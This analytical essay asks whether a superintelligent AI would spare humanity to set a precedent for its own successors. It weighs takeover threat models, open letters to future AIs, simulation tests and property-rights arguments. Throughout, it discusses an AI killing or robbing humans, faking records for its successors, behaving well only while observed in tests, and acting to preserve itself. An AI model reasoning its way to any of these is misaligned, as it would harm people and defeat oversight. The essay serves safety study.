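# Would an AI that spares its creators give its own successors a reason to spare it?

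## The argument and what it assumes

Some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed that an AI able to destroy humanity would have a selfish reason not to. Other systems will probably come after it. It may build more capable systems, copy itself, or be replaced by a system somebody else builds, and any of these successors could one day be able to destroy it. If how it treated its makers affects how later systems treat it, then killing its makers puts the AI itself at risk. The proposal is part of a wider debate about what a superintelligence, meaning an AI better than humans at practically everything, would do with people once it no longer needed them.

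In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) credited a version of this idea to the statistician I. J. Good. Vinge remembered Good's "Meta-Golden Rule" from the 1960s as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors", but could not find it in print. He liked the rule, admitted that most of his friends did not believe it, and thought the problem was that "the game-theoretic payoff is so hard to articulate". Later versions, including a 2023 open letter to a future superintelligence, try to explain the payoff.

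An AI's creator is whoever built it, which is humanity for the first AI and an earlier AI for each later one. A successor is an agent that can overpower an earlier agent and that was built by it, began as its copy, or took its place. A fork is a copy that runs separately from the original and may come to differ from it. To spare one's creators is just to leave them alive when one could destroy them.

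The argument then runs as follows.

1. An AI will be able to destroy its creators.
2. That AI will later face successors or forks able to destroy it.
3. How the AI treats its creators bears on how those successors and forks treat the AI.
4. So the AI has a selfish reason to spare its creators.

### The first two premises

Most people in this debate grant the first premise for the sake of discussion, but the argument is only worth making if the AI would otherwise destroy humanity. Nate Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, gives the usual reasons to think it would. An AI could use the biosphere's energy for something else, and even if it left the biosphere alone, enclosing the Sun to collect its output would freeze the Earth. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, agrees that AIs with all the power and no motive to keep humans alive would kill everyone,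 most likely as a by-product of industrial expansion. But Greenblatt thinks some such motive is likely, and puts the chance of human extinction after an AI takeover at around 25 per cent.

The fullest support for the second premise comes from a paper with a different purpose, Salib's *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), which argues that improved AIs threaten the AIs that make them just as AI threatens humans. Suppose an AI that wants paper clips builds a stronger system and directs it to collect the world's steel. The new system starts dismantling the hardware on which the first one runs. The paper clip AI tries to switch it off, and the steel AI destroys its creator because it could not collect steel if it were switched off.

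Copying does not obviously avoid the problem. If an AI's goal refers to the AI itself, such as maximising the metal that *it* bends, an exact copy with the same goal competes with it for metal. Salib expects goals of this kind to be common, because training has to reward a system for what that system does, not for what anyone does. The premise should therefore include forked copies as well as successors.

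Salib concludes that an AI that understands all this would prefer not to build a successor. An AI that never builds one has less to fear, so the second premise depends on someone else building the successor, or on a race that leaves the AI little choice. Salib allows that a race could have this effect but thinks AIs would find it easier than humans do to agree to stop.

### Selfishness and care

The argument is meant for an AI that does not care about humans, since one that did would not need persuading. Soares compares people to horses. The horse population collapsed after the car arrived, and the horses that remain are there because some humans enjoy having them around. Greenblatt likewise separates an AI's own preferences from outside incentives, such as payment from aliens who want humans kept alive. Fear of a successor is also an outside incentive.

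"Selfish" here means only that sparing serves the AI's own goals, whatever they are. It doesn't imply that the AI has feelings. Salib likewise treats an AI's "fears" and "reasons" as metaphors for how a capable goal-seeking system would act.

In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares include a page titled *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* They estimate that keeping eight billion people alive would take 800 gigawatts, a tiny amount for an AI that can harvest stars. They answer that the AI would still not provide it unless it cared for "that outcome or its consequences" more than for anything else it could do with 800 gigawatts. An indifferent AI does not care about the outcome, but it could have a selfish reason to care about the consequences, and the argument from successors is entirely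 about those.

The two motives also lead to different treatment of the creators. An AI that cares about people might want them to live well, even after every threat to itself had gone. A selfish AI has reason to do only the minimum that counts as sparing them, and only while the threat lasts. Greenblatt notes that an AI with a very small motive to keep humans alive might boil the oceans and keep the survivors in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors*, a post that makes a similar argument about aliens and simulators instead of successors, concedes that the survivors' lives might not be worth living. It adds that if outsiders cannot check how the creators are doing, an AI may find that killing them and faking the evidence takes fewer resources.

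### Three meanings of "precedent"

The third premise is the least certain. It amounts to the claim that sparing sets a precedent, meaning a past act that changes what later agents expect or do in a similar position. This could be true in three ways.

- The record: successors learn what the AI did to its creators and follow the example.
- The evidence: the AI's choice indicates how agents with a similar decision procedure choose, where a decision procedure is the way an agent gets from its goals and beliefs to an act. Its successors may be among those agents, and they need not see or remember anything.
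- The institution: some general practice, such as respect for property, protects every agent that may one day be the weaker party. An AI that destroys its creators weakens the practice on which it will later rely.

Which of these can motivate an AI depends on how it reasons. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* sorts the possibilities by decision theory, the study of how agents should choose under uncertainty. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects, so an AI that follows it will spare its creators only if sparing them causes something useful, which could happen through a record or an institution. Evidential decision theory recommends the act the agent would be most glad to learn it had taken, and functional decision theory recommends choosing as if every agent with the same procedure will choose alike. Under either of these two theories, a precedent can matter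 without a causal link. The post finds the motive for sparing strongest under functional decision theory and weakest under causal decision theory.

### The sparing condition

A reason can exist and still be too weak to act on. Whether this one is strong enough depends on four quantities.

- *c* is the cost to the AI of sparing its creators. It includes resources, delay and any danger from the survivors.
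- *q* is the chance that the AI later faces a successor able to destroy it whose goals it has not fixed.
- Δ (delta) is how much lower the chance is that such a successor destroys the AI if the AI spared its own creators.
- *L* is what the AI loses if a successor destroys it, in the same units as *c*.

Take an AI that has killed its creators, and let *p* be the chance that a successor of this kind destroys it when they meet. Its expected loss is *q* × *p* × *L*. Had it spared its creators, the chance would be *p* − Δ and the expected loss *q* × (*p* − Δ) × *L*, but it would also have paid *c*. Subtract one from the other and *p* disappears. Sparing pays when

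*q* × Δ × *L* > *c*.

The argument does not require successors to be gentle, because *p* cancels out. If sparing its creators lowers the AI's chance of destruction from 90 to 89 per cent, the AI gains as much as it would if the chance fell from 2 to 1 per cent.

Suppose that sparing its creators takes a millionth of the AI's resources, that being destroyed would mean losing all of them, and that *q* is 1 in 100. Then Δ must exceed one millionth divided by one hundredth, which is 1 in 10,000. If successors destroy half of all AIs that killed their creators, sparing is the better choice as long as they destroy fewer than 49.99 per cent of those that spared theirs.

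A millionth is also a high estimate. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Greenblatt thinks sparing them would mainly delay the AI, probably by less than a month, and that even preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Keeping people only as software might take a trillionth. Yudkowsky (2024) calculates that the Earth intercepts about 0.45 billionths of the Sun's light, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. If *L* is everything the AI has, putting these figures into the condition gives the following thresholds.

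| Cost of sparing, as a share of everything | Δ must exceed, if *q* is 1 in 100 | Δ must exceed, if *q* is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth (the example above) | 1 in 10,000 | 1, which is impossible |
| One billionth (upper figure for preserving the Earth, Greenblatt) | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.45 billionths (the Earth's sunlight, MIRI) | 1 in 22 million | 1 in 2,200 |
| One trillionth (humans as software, Greenblatt) | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in a million |

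Yudkowsky offers the sunlight figure as a reason for pessimism. He compares asking an AI for that sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77.18, which Arnault does not give to whoever asks. This seems right as a reply to a plea for charity, but the argument from successors is closer to an offer of insurance. If Arnault could reduce his chance of losing the whole fortune by one in a million, that would be worth $170,000 to him on average.

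The same difference weakens another objection. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes points out that a billionth of the reachable universe may still be an entire galaxy, and that a slight liking for humans would not make an AI give up a galaxy. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends the whole budget on peaches, not one per cent of it on apples. This is a serious objection if the AI is supposed to spare humans because it cares about them a little, and Greenblatt's answer is largely that "caring a little" should mean being willing to give up that small share. The objection has less force if the AI is selfish, because *L* is in the same units as *c*. An AI that values every galaxy equally should give up one galaxy to remove a two-in-a-billion chance of losing a billion of them.

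However, *L* can be much smaller than everything. Salib remarks that an AI might gladly accept replacement by a successor that shared its highest priorities exactly, since it would then lose almost nothing. Greenblatt observes that for an AI that heavily discounts the future, a month's delay could be far worse than these estimates suggest. Such an AI would also care less about a successor that might attack long afterwards, so impatience raises *c* and lowers *L*.

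### Small effects in the other direction

If sparing humanity takes only a billionth of an AI's resources, any effect larger than that can decide whether the AI does it, and some of those effects favour killing. Soares argues that a humanity that has just produced a superintelligence could produce another, and that taking people apart may be easier than guarding against whatever they build next. Christiano replied that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious inconvenience from humans well below one in a billion. That risk is tiny by ordinary standards but not so tiny here, because a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything is an expected loss of a billionth of everything.

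Δ could be negative. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* admits that an AI using evidential reasoning might take destroying its creators as a sign that it is ruthless and efficient, and might believe that ruthless and efficient agents are the ones that survive. Such an AI would see sparing its creators as evidence that it is less likely to survive. The post gives no numbers for this possibility or for its opposite, and it is hard to see where anyone would get them. Nobody can estimate by introspection whether a precedent shifts a successor's behaviour by one part in ten billion, or in which direction. The low thresholds in the table mean that almost any positive Δ would be enough, but they give no reason to think that Δ is positive.

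### The AI that controls its successors

The definition of *q* raises a harder problem, because it counts only successors whose goals the AI has not fixed. If an agent has complete goal control, meaning it can fix what its successors will want and keep it fixed, none of them count toward *q*. The left side of the condition is then zero, and setting a precedent does not justify giving up even a trillionth of the agent's resources.

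Salib grants that an AI that had solved alignment, meaning how to give an AI the goals one intends it to have, could improve itself without risk. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes AIs competent and coordinated enough to prevent unintended changes of values in their descendants, "however distant". Salib also argues that aligning a stronger AI is about as hard for an AI as it is for humans, which would keep *q* well above zero for some time. But together the two premises require an AI that is capable enough to destroy humanity and not yet capable enough to control what it builds, and it is unclear whether one AI would be both, or for how long.

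## Two letters asking a future AI to spare humanity

Some people have written open letters to a future AI, arguing that it should spare humanity. They expect it to read what humans have written about AI, in training or later. Two of these letters include the argument from successors. James Miller, an economist at Smith College in Massachusetts, posted *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* in March 2023 with Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller. Alexey Turchin posted *Message to any future AI* in November 2017 and was still revising it in 2021.

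Both letters address an AI that neither loves nor hates people. The authors cannot know what such an AI will want or believe, so they offer it many reasons, about 40 by Turchin's count. Most involve aliens, simulations or ways humans might still be useful to the AI. Miller and his co-authors discuss the AI's successors in one paragraph.

### Control at a distance

That paragraph, "Interacting with Agents You Create", concerns an AI with no dangerous rivals left. It has five steps.

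1. The AI may create agents that act for it far away.
2. Nothing travels faster than light, so its control over these agents will be imperfect.
3. Their goals may drift away from the AI's, or they may end up with a distorted version of them.
4. Some of these agents may then be able and willing to harm the AI.
5. By sparing humanity, the AI takes a step towards an equilibrium in which agents do not eliminate their creators, and so have less to fear from their own creations.

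An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that nobody gains by abandoning alone.

If an AI on Earth sent an order to an agent 1,000 light years away, the order would take 1,000 years to arrive and the answer would take another 1,000 to come back. In the meantime, the agent would have to act on its own judgement, and it could rebuild itself many times.

The delay stops the AI from correcting a change in an agent's goals, but it does not cause the change. In an online discussion titled *AI and the paperclip problem*, one participant argues that an AI has code describing its goal, and that copying this code into a new system looks much easier than turning human values into code. This is plausible for an exact copy, but less so for a redesigned successor or for an AI whose goals came from training and are not written in its code. The same participant adds that an AI that values every paper clip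 equally need not be confident of success, because even a small chance of an astronomical number of them is worth a gamble. Such an AI might knowingly send out agents that it only partly trusts, in which case *q*, the chance of later facing a dangerous successor whose goals it has not fixed, would stay above zero.

Distance also protects the creator, which Miller and colleagues do not consider. If the agent 1,000 light years away launches an attack at 90 per cent of the speed of light, its ships take about 1,111 years to arrive, but light from the launch arrives after 1,000, giving the creator about 111 years of warning. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, the warning is about ten years. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* (2025), a forum post, assumes that a hostile AI would spread faster by transmitting malicious code than by sending ships. Code sent at the speed of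 light would give no warning, but the creator could refuse to run it.

An AI spread over many stars also has less to lose in any one attack. Suppose a rebel agent could take a thousandth of what the AI has, so *L* is a thousandth of everything. If sparing humanity uses a billionth of what the AI has and *q* is 1 in 100, Δ must exceed 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10 million when the AI could lose everything.

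The AI could also police its outposts. One critic of the letter imagines ships that visit each neighbouring star every century, or even every decade, with new instructions and the means to attack any outpost that has rebelled. The AI on board could stay switched off during the voyage, so it would have little chance to change. These patrols would lower *q*, although each patrol is also an agent out of its creator's reach.

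### What the distant agents would know

The last step of the paragraph needs a link between how these agents behave and what happened to humans long before, but Miller and colleagues do not supply one. A distant agent would have to know what the AI did, but it gets its history from the AI. An AI that had killed everyone could give its agents records showing that humans were content, or that they had destroyed themselves in a nuclear war. A fork would remember the killing unless the AI edited its memory.

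A reader of the letter said the same problem arises with aliens. If the AI met a civilisation of kindly octopus-like beings, it could hide its real past, claim that similar beings had created it, and manufacture a few as evidence. Turchin replied that the aliens might already have picked up human radio signals, which left Earth before the AI existed and which it cannot overtake.

This is a reasonable answer about aliens, but it fails for the AI's own agents. An agent that travels slower than light can never catch up with signals that left Earth before it did, so it can receive only those sent after its departure. If the AI killed the humans before sending out its agents, the agents would have little evidence except the AI's account.

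The successors would also need a reason to care whether the AI had spared humans. The same reader denied that sparing humans is good evidence of anything else. An AI could be kind to people who have nothing to offer without being cooperative with powerful trading partners, or the reverse. An AI that wanted to prove itself trustworthy would look for the proof that used the fewest resources, and some cryptographic method might need only a fraction of a joule. This objection seems right if sparing humans is meant to signal character. It matters less if successors just copy what the AI did, but the letter doesn't explain why they would.

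Kanad Chakrabarti (2025), who rewrote the letter, turns the equilibrium into a "norm" against eliminating one's creators, "absent overridingly strong reasons to do so". This is a large exception, because an agent that is considering whether to destroy its creator probably believes it has strong reasons. In a footnote, Chakrabarti concedes that intuitions about norms come from creatures with short lives, short communication distances and similar minds, and will probably not apply to an AI without significant changes. This is awkward for the argument, because the agents are dangerous only if distances are long, but distances must be short for them to stay in touch with the norm.

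*Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes that humans broadcast a rule to other civilisations in advance, asking them to treat an AI better if it treated its creators well and promising to do the same for any AI they create. The post suggests aiming at the Andromeda galaxy. To be sure nobody had heard, an AI would have to wait about five million years for light to go there and back. Commenters objected that the signal would need enormous energy and would almost certainly not get through. A defender answered that the broadcast is meant mainly to influence the AI on Earth, much as a victim might shout an attacker's name out of a window without knowing whether the police are outside. This might work on an AI that is unsure about aliens, but it would do little about the AI's own agents, who can hear the rule and still have no reason to enforce it.

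### Setting an example for a successor

In *Message to Any Future AI* (2021), the later version of his letter, Turchin warns that an AI may struggle to control its own successors, a point Salib would later develop. He argues that a flawed successor would be worse for the AI than being switched off, because humans would probably correct the AI and start it again, whereas a flawed successor that won would allow no further versions. He therefore advises the AI to improve slowly, by learning and buying hardware. An AI that took this advice would have fewer successors to fear, and so less reason to set them an example.

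The 2021 version has an argument, missing from the 2017 one, for an AI that does expect to build another. Turchin tells such an AI that "your own future will cooperate with you if you cooperate with your past". He argues that the AI will have to give its successor a cooperative decision theory, under which an agent keeps its side of a bargain even after the other side can no longer enforce it. His model is Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle about whether to pay a driver who has already rescued you. The best way to pass the theory on, he argues, is for the AI to follow it and be seen to follow it. Humans created the AI and can no longer make it return the favor, so by sparing them it can show its successor that it returns favors anyway.

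If the AI can install a decision theory directly in its successor, it does not need to set an example by sparing humans, just as a programmer does not need to play chess well to write a program that does. If it cannot, the successor has to learn from the AI's conduct, including whatever the AI did to gain power over its makers. Turchin doesn't explain why the successor would copy the mercy and not the takeover. He compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When the same two players meet repeatedly, cooperation can be the better choice because each can punish the other later. But humans would not be able to punish the AI, and its successor was not a party to the original bargain.

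Elsewhere in the message, Turchin proposes a pact in which the AI's "grandchildren" count as observers who would take its treatment of humanity as evidence of how it treats others. A reader of the 2017 version thought this worked even without a pact. The reader argued that an agent that cooperates early has a better chance of proving it is cooperative, because later it may be unable to rewrite itself in a way that others would accept.

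Turchin agreed, and compared this to a reputation that someone starts building at school. A person who behaves badly only when nobody will ever know has to predict everything that others will ever find out, so it is easier to be nice from the start. This is his best answer to the problem of faked histories, since a lie has to survive every later investigation. However, an AI that writes its own agents' memories can hide a lie from them more easily than a schoolchild can hide one from other people.

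### Parent AIs that test their children

Turchin also expects a "parent AI" to test each new version of itself, or "child AI", in a simulation before releasing it. The child meets weak creators there and does not know whether the world is real or who its real creator is. If it harms the weak creators, the parent will probably turn it off.

The parent does this because it will soon be a creator weaker than its creation. It is testing for what Turchin calls "general benevolence", a built-in readiness to help and cooperate with any agent. He compares the test to judging people by how they treat pets, children and employees. In the 2021 version he adds that the simulator may have given the AI a random goal, such as making paper clips, to check that its decision procedure is safe whatever its goal.

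An AI that finds itself in charge of a helpless humanity might be a child in such a test, so Turchin concludes that it should behave as if it were one.

This gives the AI a reason to fear an earlier agent rather than a later one, and it may even weaken the argument from successors. A parent that killed its own creators can run the test just as well as one that spared them. If the test is reliable, the parent releases only children that will not attack it, so *q* falls towards zero and the parent no longer needs to set a good example. If the test is unreliable, *q* stays higher, but the child has less reason to fear the test.

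The test is also supposed to screen out the very AI that the letter addresses. Turchin writes that only generous altruism counts and that the test must not contain proof of future punishment. He contrasts general benevolence with the kind that an AI shows only while it is observed. A paper clip maximiser that spares humans because a parent may be watching has the second kind, and a careful parent would want to detect that. The maximiser may still pass if the parent can see only its behaviour.

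Turchin presents his message as one of the clues that the AI may be in a simulation. A reader asked why a test would contain clues, since the AI might learn to behave well only where it found them and then misbehave in the real world. Turchin replied that humans can raise the AI's uncertainty without planting clues in the simulation, by publicly committing now to run such tests later. He took the idea from Rolf Nelson, who promised in 2007 that if humanity ever got a friendly AI, it would simulate hostile ones and turn off those that destroyed humanity.

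### Turchin's numbers

Turchin gives three rough guesses at the share of its resources the AI would have to use to be benevolent. One, in the argument about setting an example, is less than 0.1 per cent. Another, used in most of the message, is one millionth, which is meant to cover a convincing imitation of a benevolent AI and not just humanity's survival.

Turchin calculates the lowest figure from the International Space Station, which he takes to weigh 300 tonnes and support six people. He supposes that an AI could manage with 10 tonnes per person, so a habitat for all of humanity would weigh about 100 billion tonnes. The Earth weighs 60 billion times as much, and he counts it as half of the solid material within easy reach in the inner solar system. The habitat would therefore take less than one part in 100 billion of that material.

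This is what the AI would give up to keep people in a space station after taking the planet apart. Keeping the Earth as well would deny it half of the easily available material, and Turchin says this option would require the most resources from an AI in its early stages. MIRI's figure of 0.45 billionths is so much lower because it is based on the sunlight the Earth intercepts, not the planet's material.

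For the chance of a test, Turchin multiplies three guesses, which he describes as minimal:

- 0.5 that the AI is in a simulation;
- 0.1 that the simulation is testing its behaviour;
- 0.1 that the main thing under test is whether it is violent towards its creators.

The product is 0.005, or 1 in 200. He compares this with a loss of one millionth and concludes that the AI gains at least 5,000 times what it gives up.

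He gives no figure for *q* or Δ. The table below uses the earlier example of *q* = 1 in 100 for successors. For tests, *q* is the chance of a test, and Δ is how much sparing changes the chance of shutdown. *L* is everything the AI has.

| Cost of sparing, as a share of everything (Turchin) | Successors: Δ must exceed | Tests: the fall in the chance of shutdown must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 |
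| One millionth | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| One part in 100 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 in 500 million |

Turchin's factor of 5,000 is based on the largest possible effect, where the tester always shuts down an AI that kills its creators and never shuts down one that spares them. The argument can still work with a much smaller effect, as long as sparing its creators makes an AI less likely to be shut down. By his own guesses, nine out of ten behavioural tests are mainly about something else. Some testers might be looking for an AI that wins wars, and they would shut down one that hesitated. If such tests were as common as tests of mercy, their effects would cancel out. Turchin does not estimate how common they are.

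### An AI that ignores simulations

Donald Hobson, who commented on an early version of the message, objected that an AI may care only about the real world. It may want real paper clips, for instance, and regard simulated ones as worthless. If it is in a simulation, nothing it does changes the number of real paper clips, so it will act as though it were in the real world even if it suspects otherwise. In the sparing condition, *L* is zero for any loss inside a simulation, so avoiding a 1 in 200 chance of such a loss is not worth even one part in 100 billion to the AI.

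In several of his replies, Turchin places the observer in the real world. Aliens may be watching the Earth or keeping it as a kind of zoo, or humans may have secretly built another AI. These replies again depend on reputation, and therefore on the claim that observers will judge an AI by how it treats the weak. Turchin also mentions that the laws of nature might run simulations that have no owner. Simulations would then be the only reality, and ignoring them would make no sense.

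His strongest reply is about tests before release. Suppose builders routinely run an AI in a simulation and release a copy into the real world only if it behaves. If the AI kills its creators in the test, no copy of it will ever make a real paper clip. The loss here is real and potentially enormous. The AI doesn't need an unusual decision theory to see this, because passing the test causes the release.

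However, the motive lasts only while the AI cannot tell the test from the real thing. Turchin suggests that the simulation could mislead the AI about its age and powers, so that even an AI that seemed to rule a galaxy could not be certain it was not being tested. A parent AI might be able to do this, but humans would find it far harder to fake a galaxy for a mind more capable than their own, and their survival depends on how the first such mind behaves. Turchin's reply therefore works on the first AI mainly if that AI suspects that something more advanced than humans built it.

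Turchin and James Miller later addressed *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation* (2025) to an AI that they believe may already be running our world as a simulation. They tell this AI that it may be in a simulation too, and that observers above it may judge it by how it treats humanity. Hobson's objection applies here as well. The letter omits the argument about agents that the AI might create. In the discussion of the 2023 letter, Turchin had already ranked an AI's own next versions below aliens and simulators as reasons to keep humans alive.

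### How an AI might read the letters

The AI would know who wrote the letters and why. In a forum discussion of *Message to Any Future AI*, a reader told Turchin he had shown that he was highly motivated to argue against extermination, whether or not it was in the AI's interest. An AI can check an argument without trusting the person who makes it, but it should notice that Turchin looked hard for reasons on only one side.

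Turchin replied that he is writing for a "Young AI", which is more capable than humans but still improving itself. He reckons that an AI that thinks 100 times as fast as he does would need about three days to repeat his year of work on the message, which is a long time in a race against other AIs. He puts the chance that his message, or a better one, makes an unsafe AI safer at around 1 per cent. A critic of the 2023 letter put it "between 0 and 0 percent", rounded to the nearest per cent, because an AI able to wipe out humanity would not need a letter to find a sound argument. This is a good objection to writing letters, but not to the argument itself, which an AI could work out unaided.

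A letter in an AI's training data might also influence the AI without persuading it of anything. Some readers of both letters hoped for this. About five years after Turchin first posted his message, one of them asked ChatGPT about it. The chatbot described an article on how humans can be kind to future intelligent beings, nearly the reverse of Turchin's request.

Other readers worried that the letters sound like threats. Miller and colleagues warn the AI that its code may contain a hidden trap and that it may be in a simulation testing its intentions. Turchin goes much further, telling the AI that it may face "infinite negative utility", a hell defined by its own goals, and that even its first thought of revolt could set off an alarm. One reader quoted Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had warned that an AI might take some of the 2023 letter's reasons as threats or blackmail, and asked the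 authors to rewrite it. Another thought the passage on simulations might make an AI more deceptive.

Threats can raise *c*, the cost of sparing humans. If a letter convinced an AI that the chance of humans destroying it was even one in a billion higher, *c* would rise by as much as Greenblatt's upper figure for preserving the whole Earth. The paragraph about created agents avoids this problem because the danger it describes would come from the AI's own creations, and killing humans would not remove it.

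## Humans as retirees in an economy run by AIs

The argument in both letters depends on an AI's successors caring how it treated humans, but neither letter explains why they would. A shared legal order could give them a reason. If humans and AIs own property under the same law, robbing the humans weakens a rule that protects everyone else's property, so every owner has a reason to object. The economist Robin Hanson has argued along these lines since 1994.

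In this version, the law protects humans as it protects any owner who can no longer work or fight, not because they created the AIs. An AI that defends the law to protect itself spares its creators as a side effect.

### Fear of being next

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined a world in which engineers can copy human brains into computers but cannot yet design an intelligent machine. The copies, which he called uploads and later "ems" (short for emulations), would soon do most of the work. Hanson asked what would stop them from taking everything by force, and compared them to short people, who could kill all the tall people tonight. Short people have a reason not to, because they know that blond people might be killed next week, and some short people are blond. A footnote extends the argument to AIs capable of wanting to revolt.

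In 2009 Hanson explained the mechanism more fully. Everyone outside a small group could agree to suspend the law, rob the group and then carry on as before. Retirees would be an obvious target. But *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* points out that such a robbery takes a lot of organising, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. Once people have organised one robbery, the next is easier. Each member of the winning coalition then has more reason to fear being among the next victims, and anyone who foresees this will count it as a reason against the first robbery.

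Victims who live among everyone else are also harder to rob. They hear early of plans to rob them, retaliate against whoever proposed the plan and suggest other victims instead, and their ruin hurts the people who deal with them. Neighbouring nations fight and slaves rebel, but short people, who live among tall people, don't rise up against them. Hanson therefore advised against segregating uploads or treating them as property.

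Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) applies this to humans who have stopped working. Humans own everything at the start, so they could keep land, shares and patents and live on the income. Ems may expect to retire, though they do not expect to become human, and em retirees "are vulnerable in similar ways to humans". An em that plans to retire can be almost certain that it will one day be weaker than the ems still at work, so *q* is close to 1 in the sparing condition, *q* × Δ × *L* > *c*.

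However, *c* is much larger than before. The earlier estimates of a billionth of an AI's resources or less were for keeping people alive, whereas respecting their property means taking none of it. Suppose that AIs own everything humans do not, that they would divide what they took from humans in proportion to what each already owns, and that each AI is certain to be weak one day and could then lose everything. Then Δ is how much robbing the humans would raise an AI's own chance of being robbed later.

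| Humans' share of all property | Each AI's gain, relative to what it owns | Δ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 100 per cent | 1, which is impossible |
| 10 per cent | 11 per cent | 1 in 9 |
| 1 per cent | 1 per cent | 1 in 99 |
| One millionth | One millionth | 1 in a million |

The AIs' fear of being robbed next is therefore not enough to protect the property of humans who own half the world. That fear protects humans better as their share shrinks, if they still have a share by then. In the early years they would need some other protection, such as the damage that a robbery would do to production, or their ability to fight back.

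The AIs could also take the humans' property and leave them alive, which would count as sparing them. But an AI that expects to retire wants to keep its savings as well as its life, so it has a reason to defend a rule that protects both.

### A hundred generations in one year

Hanson's colleague and fellow economist Bryan Caplan thought the argument much weaker than it looked. Ems run so fast that they live through millennia in one human year. Caplan (2016) calculated that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, humans would face a chance of about 40 per cent every year. That figure implies about 100 generations a year. Over two years the chance would be more than 60 per cent.

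In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson answered that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and no guarantee, and that he could say little about what would follow the age of em, which might last only a year or two. Caplan replied that his argument implied humans would probably be wiped out about a year into the age of em, and asked Hanson what was wrong with it. Caplan's "probably" is too strong, since a 40 per cent chance of being wiped out leaves humans more likely than not to survive the first year, but correcting it does little to defend Hanson's position.

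A better answer is that the chance could change from one generation to the next. If it started at 0.5 per cent and halved with each generation, the total chance would never reach 1 per cent. Respect for property might strengthen in this way, as each generation of ems retired safely and the next came to expect the same. It might also weaken, since humans would seem slower and stranger to each new generation. Neither economist gives any evidence about which is more likely.

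Still, Caplan's calculation shows how reliable the institution would have to be. With a hundred AI generations a year, keeping the annual risk to humans at about 0.1 per cent would require a risk of no more than about 1 in 100,000 per generation. A hundred human generations take well over 2,000 years, and few if any human legal systems have protected the same owners for that long.

Caplan did not expect a revolt. He thought people would copy only docile workers. If so, the ems' docility would keep humans safe, and the law would add little protection.

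### Why law holds, and where it might stop

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, at first doubted Hanson's claim but came to partly agree with it. She describes law, in the relevant sense, as a standing commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. A strong agent that robs a weak one therefore faces a coalition stronger than itself.

Grace found two things that sustain the commitment without depending on human nature. One is that conspiracy is difficult. Plotters have to recruit a majority without word reaching anyone who would punish them, and anyone they approach takes a risk just by keeping quiet. The other is the fear that Hanson described.

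Compassion and conformity may also help protect retirees, and AIs might have neither. This weakens the example of retirees, because most people have parents and grandparents and would protect them even if they had no fear for themselves. Grace suggested looking instead at groups that many people would happily rob, such as criminals and hated minorities. Her impression was that the law leaves even these groups much better off than they would be without it, but she had not studied this closely.

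Grace also saw how machines might rob humans once and then stop. If society divides cleanly into humans and machines, a machine that proposes to rob the humans can expect other machines to take its side, so it needs less secret recruiting. The boundary would be a focal point, meaning an option that agents settle on because each expects the others to. If no other division is as clear, the robbery looks like a special case, and machines have little reason to expect a second one. Grace therefore hoped for a great variety of robots and human-robot mixtures, all under the same laws, with trade and friendship across every boundary.

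Economic theory gives this worry some support. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) studies which ruling groups can last without turning on their own members. It finds that under simple majority rule, groups of three or more can be stable, but groups of two almost never are, because the stronger member can get rid of the weaker. In a group of three where no member is stronger than the other two combined, any two could remove the third, but the weaker of the two refuses because the stronger could then remove it as well.

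If humans own property but have no power, three AIs of similar strength could rob them and stop there. Each AI would still be safe from the other two, since the humans contributed nothing to the balance of power among the AIs. The AIs' fear of one another would protect only the AIs. Hanson's argument works here only if the AIs take the robbery as a sign of what others will do next.

### AIs that expect to become obsolete

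*The case for AI property rights*, an essay by Guive Assadi last edited in January 2026, proposes that AIs with lasting goals should be free to earn wages, own property and make contracts. Assadi argues that such AIs might spare humans because they would have something to lose if property became insecure. He works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories.

The proposal resembles one by Salib and Goldstein (2026) in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They model humans and AIs under present law as players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other. They argue that basic private rights for AIs could reduce the danger. Assadi notes that their plan relies on AIs wanting to buy human labour. His own is meant to work even when there is no demand for human labour and humans live entirely on what they own.

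*On Owning Galaxies* argues that property rights are entries in government databases that people already routinely ignore, and that it is not credible that they would survive the arrival of superintelligence. It is right that nothing in physics obliges an AI to respect a land registry. But Assadi thinks property lasts because it solves a coordination problem. He points out that hunter-gatherers often force a successful hunter to share the meat, so strong property rights cannot be a human instinct that AIs would lack. They developed in large societies whose members needed to know what others would leave alone.

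Daniel Filan questioned Assadi about the argument in February 2026 on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. Assadi imagined three grades of AI, A, B and C, all more capable than humans, with A the weakest and C the strongest. If the B and C AIs proposed to rob the humans, the A AIs would notice that they are the next weakest.

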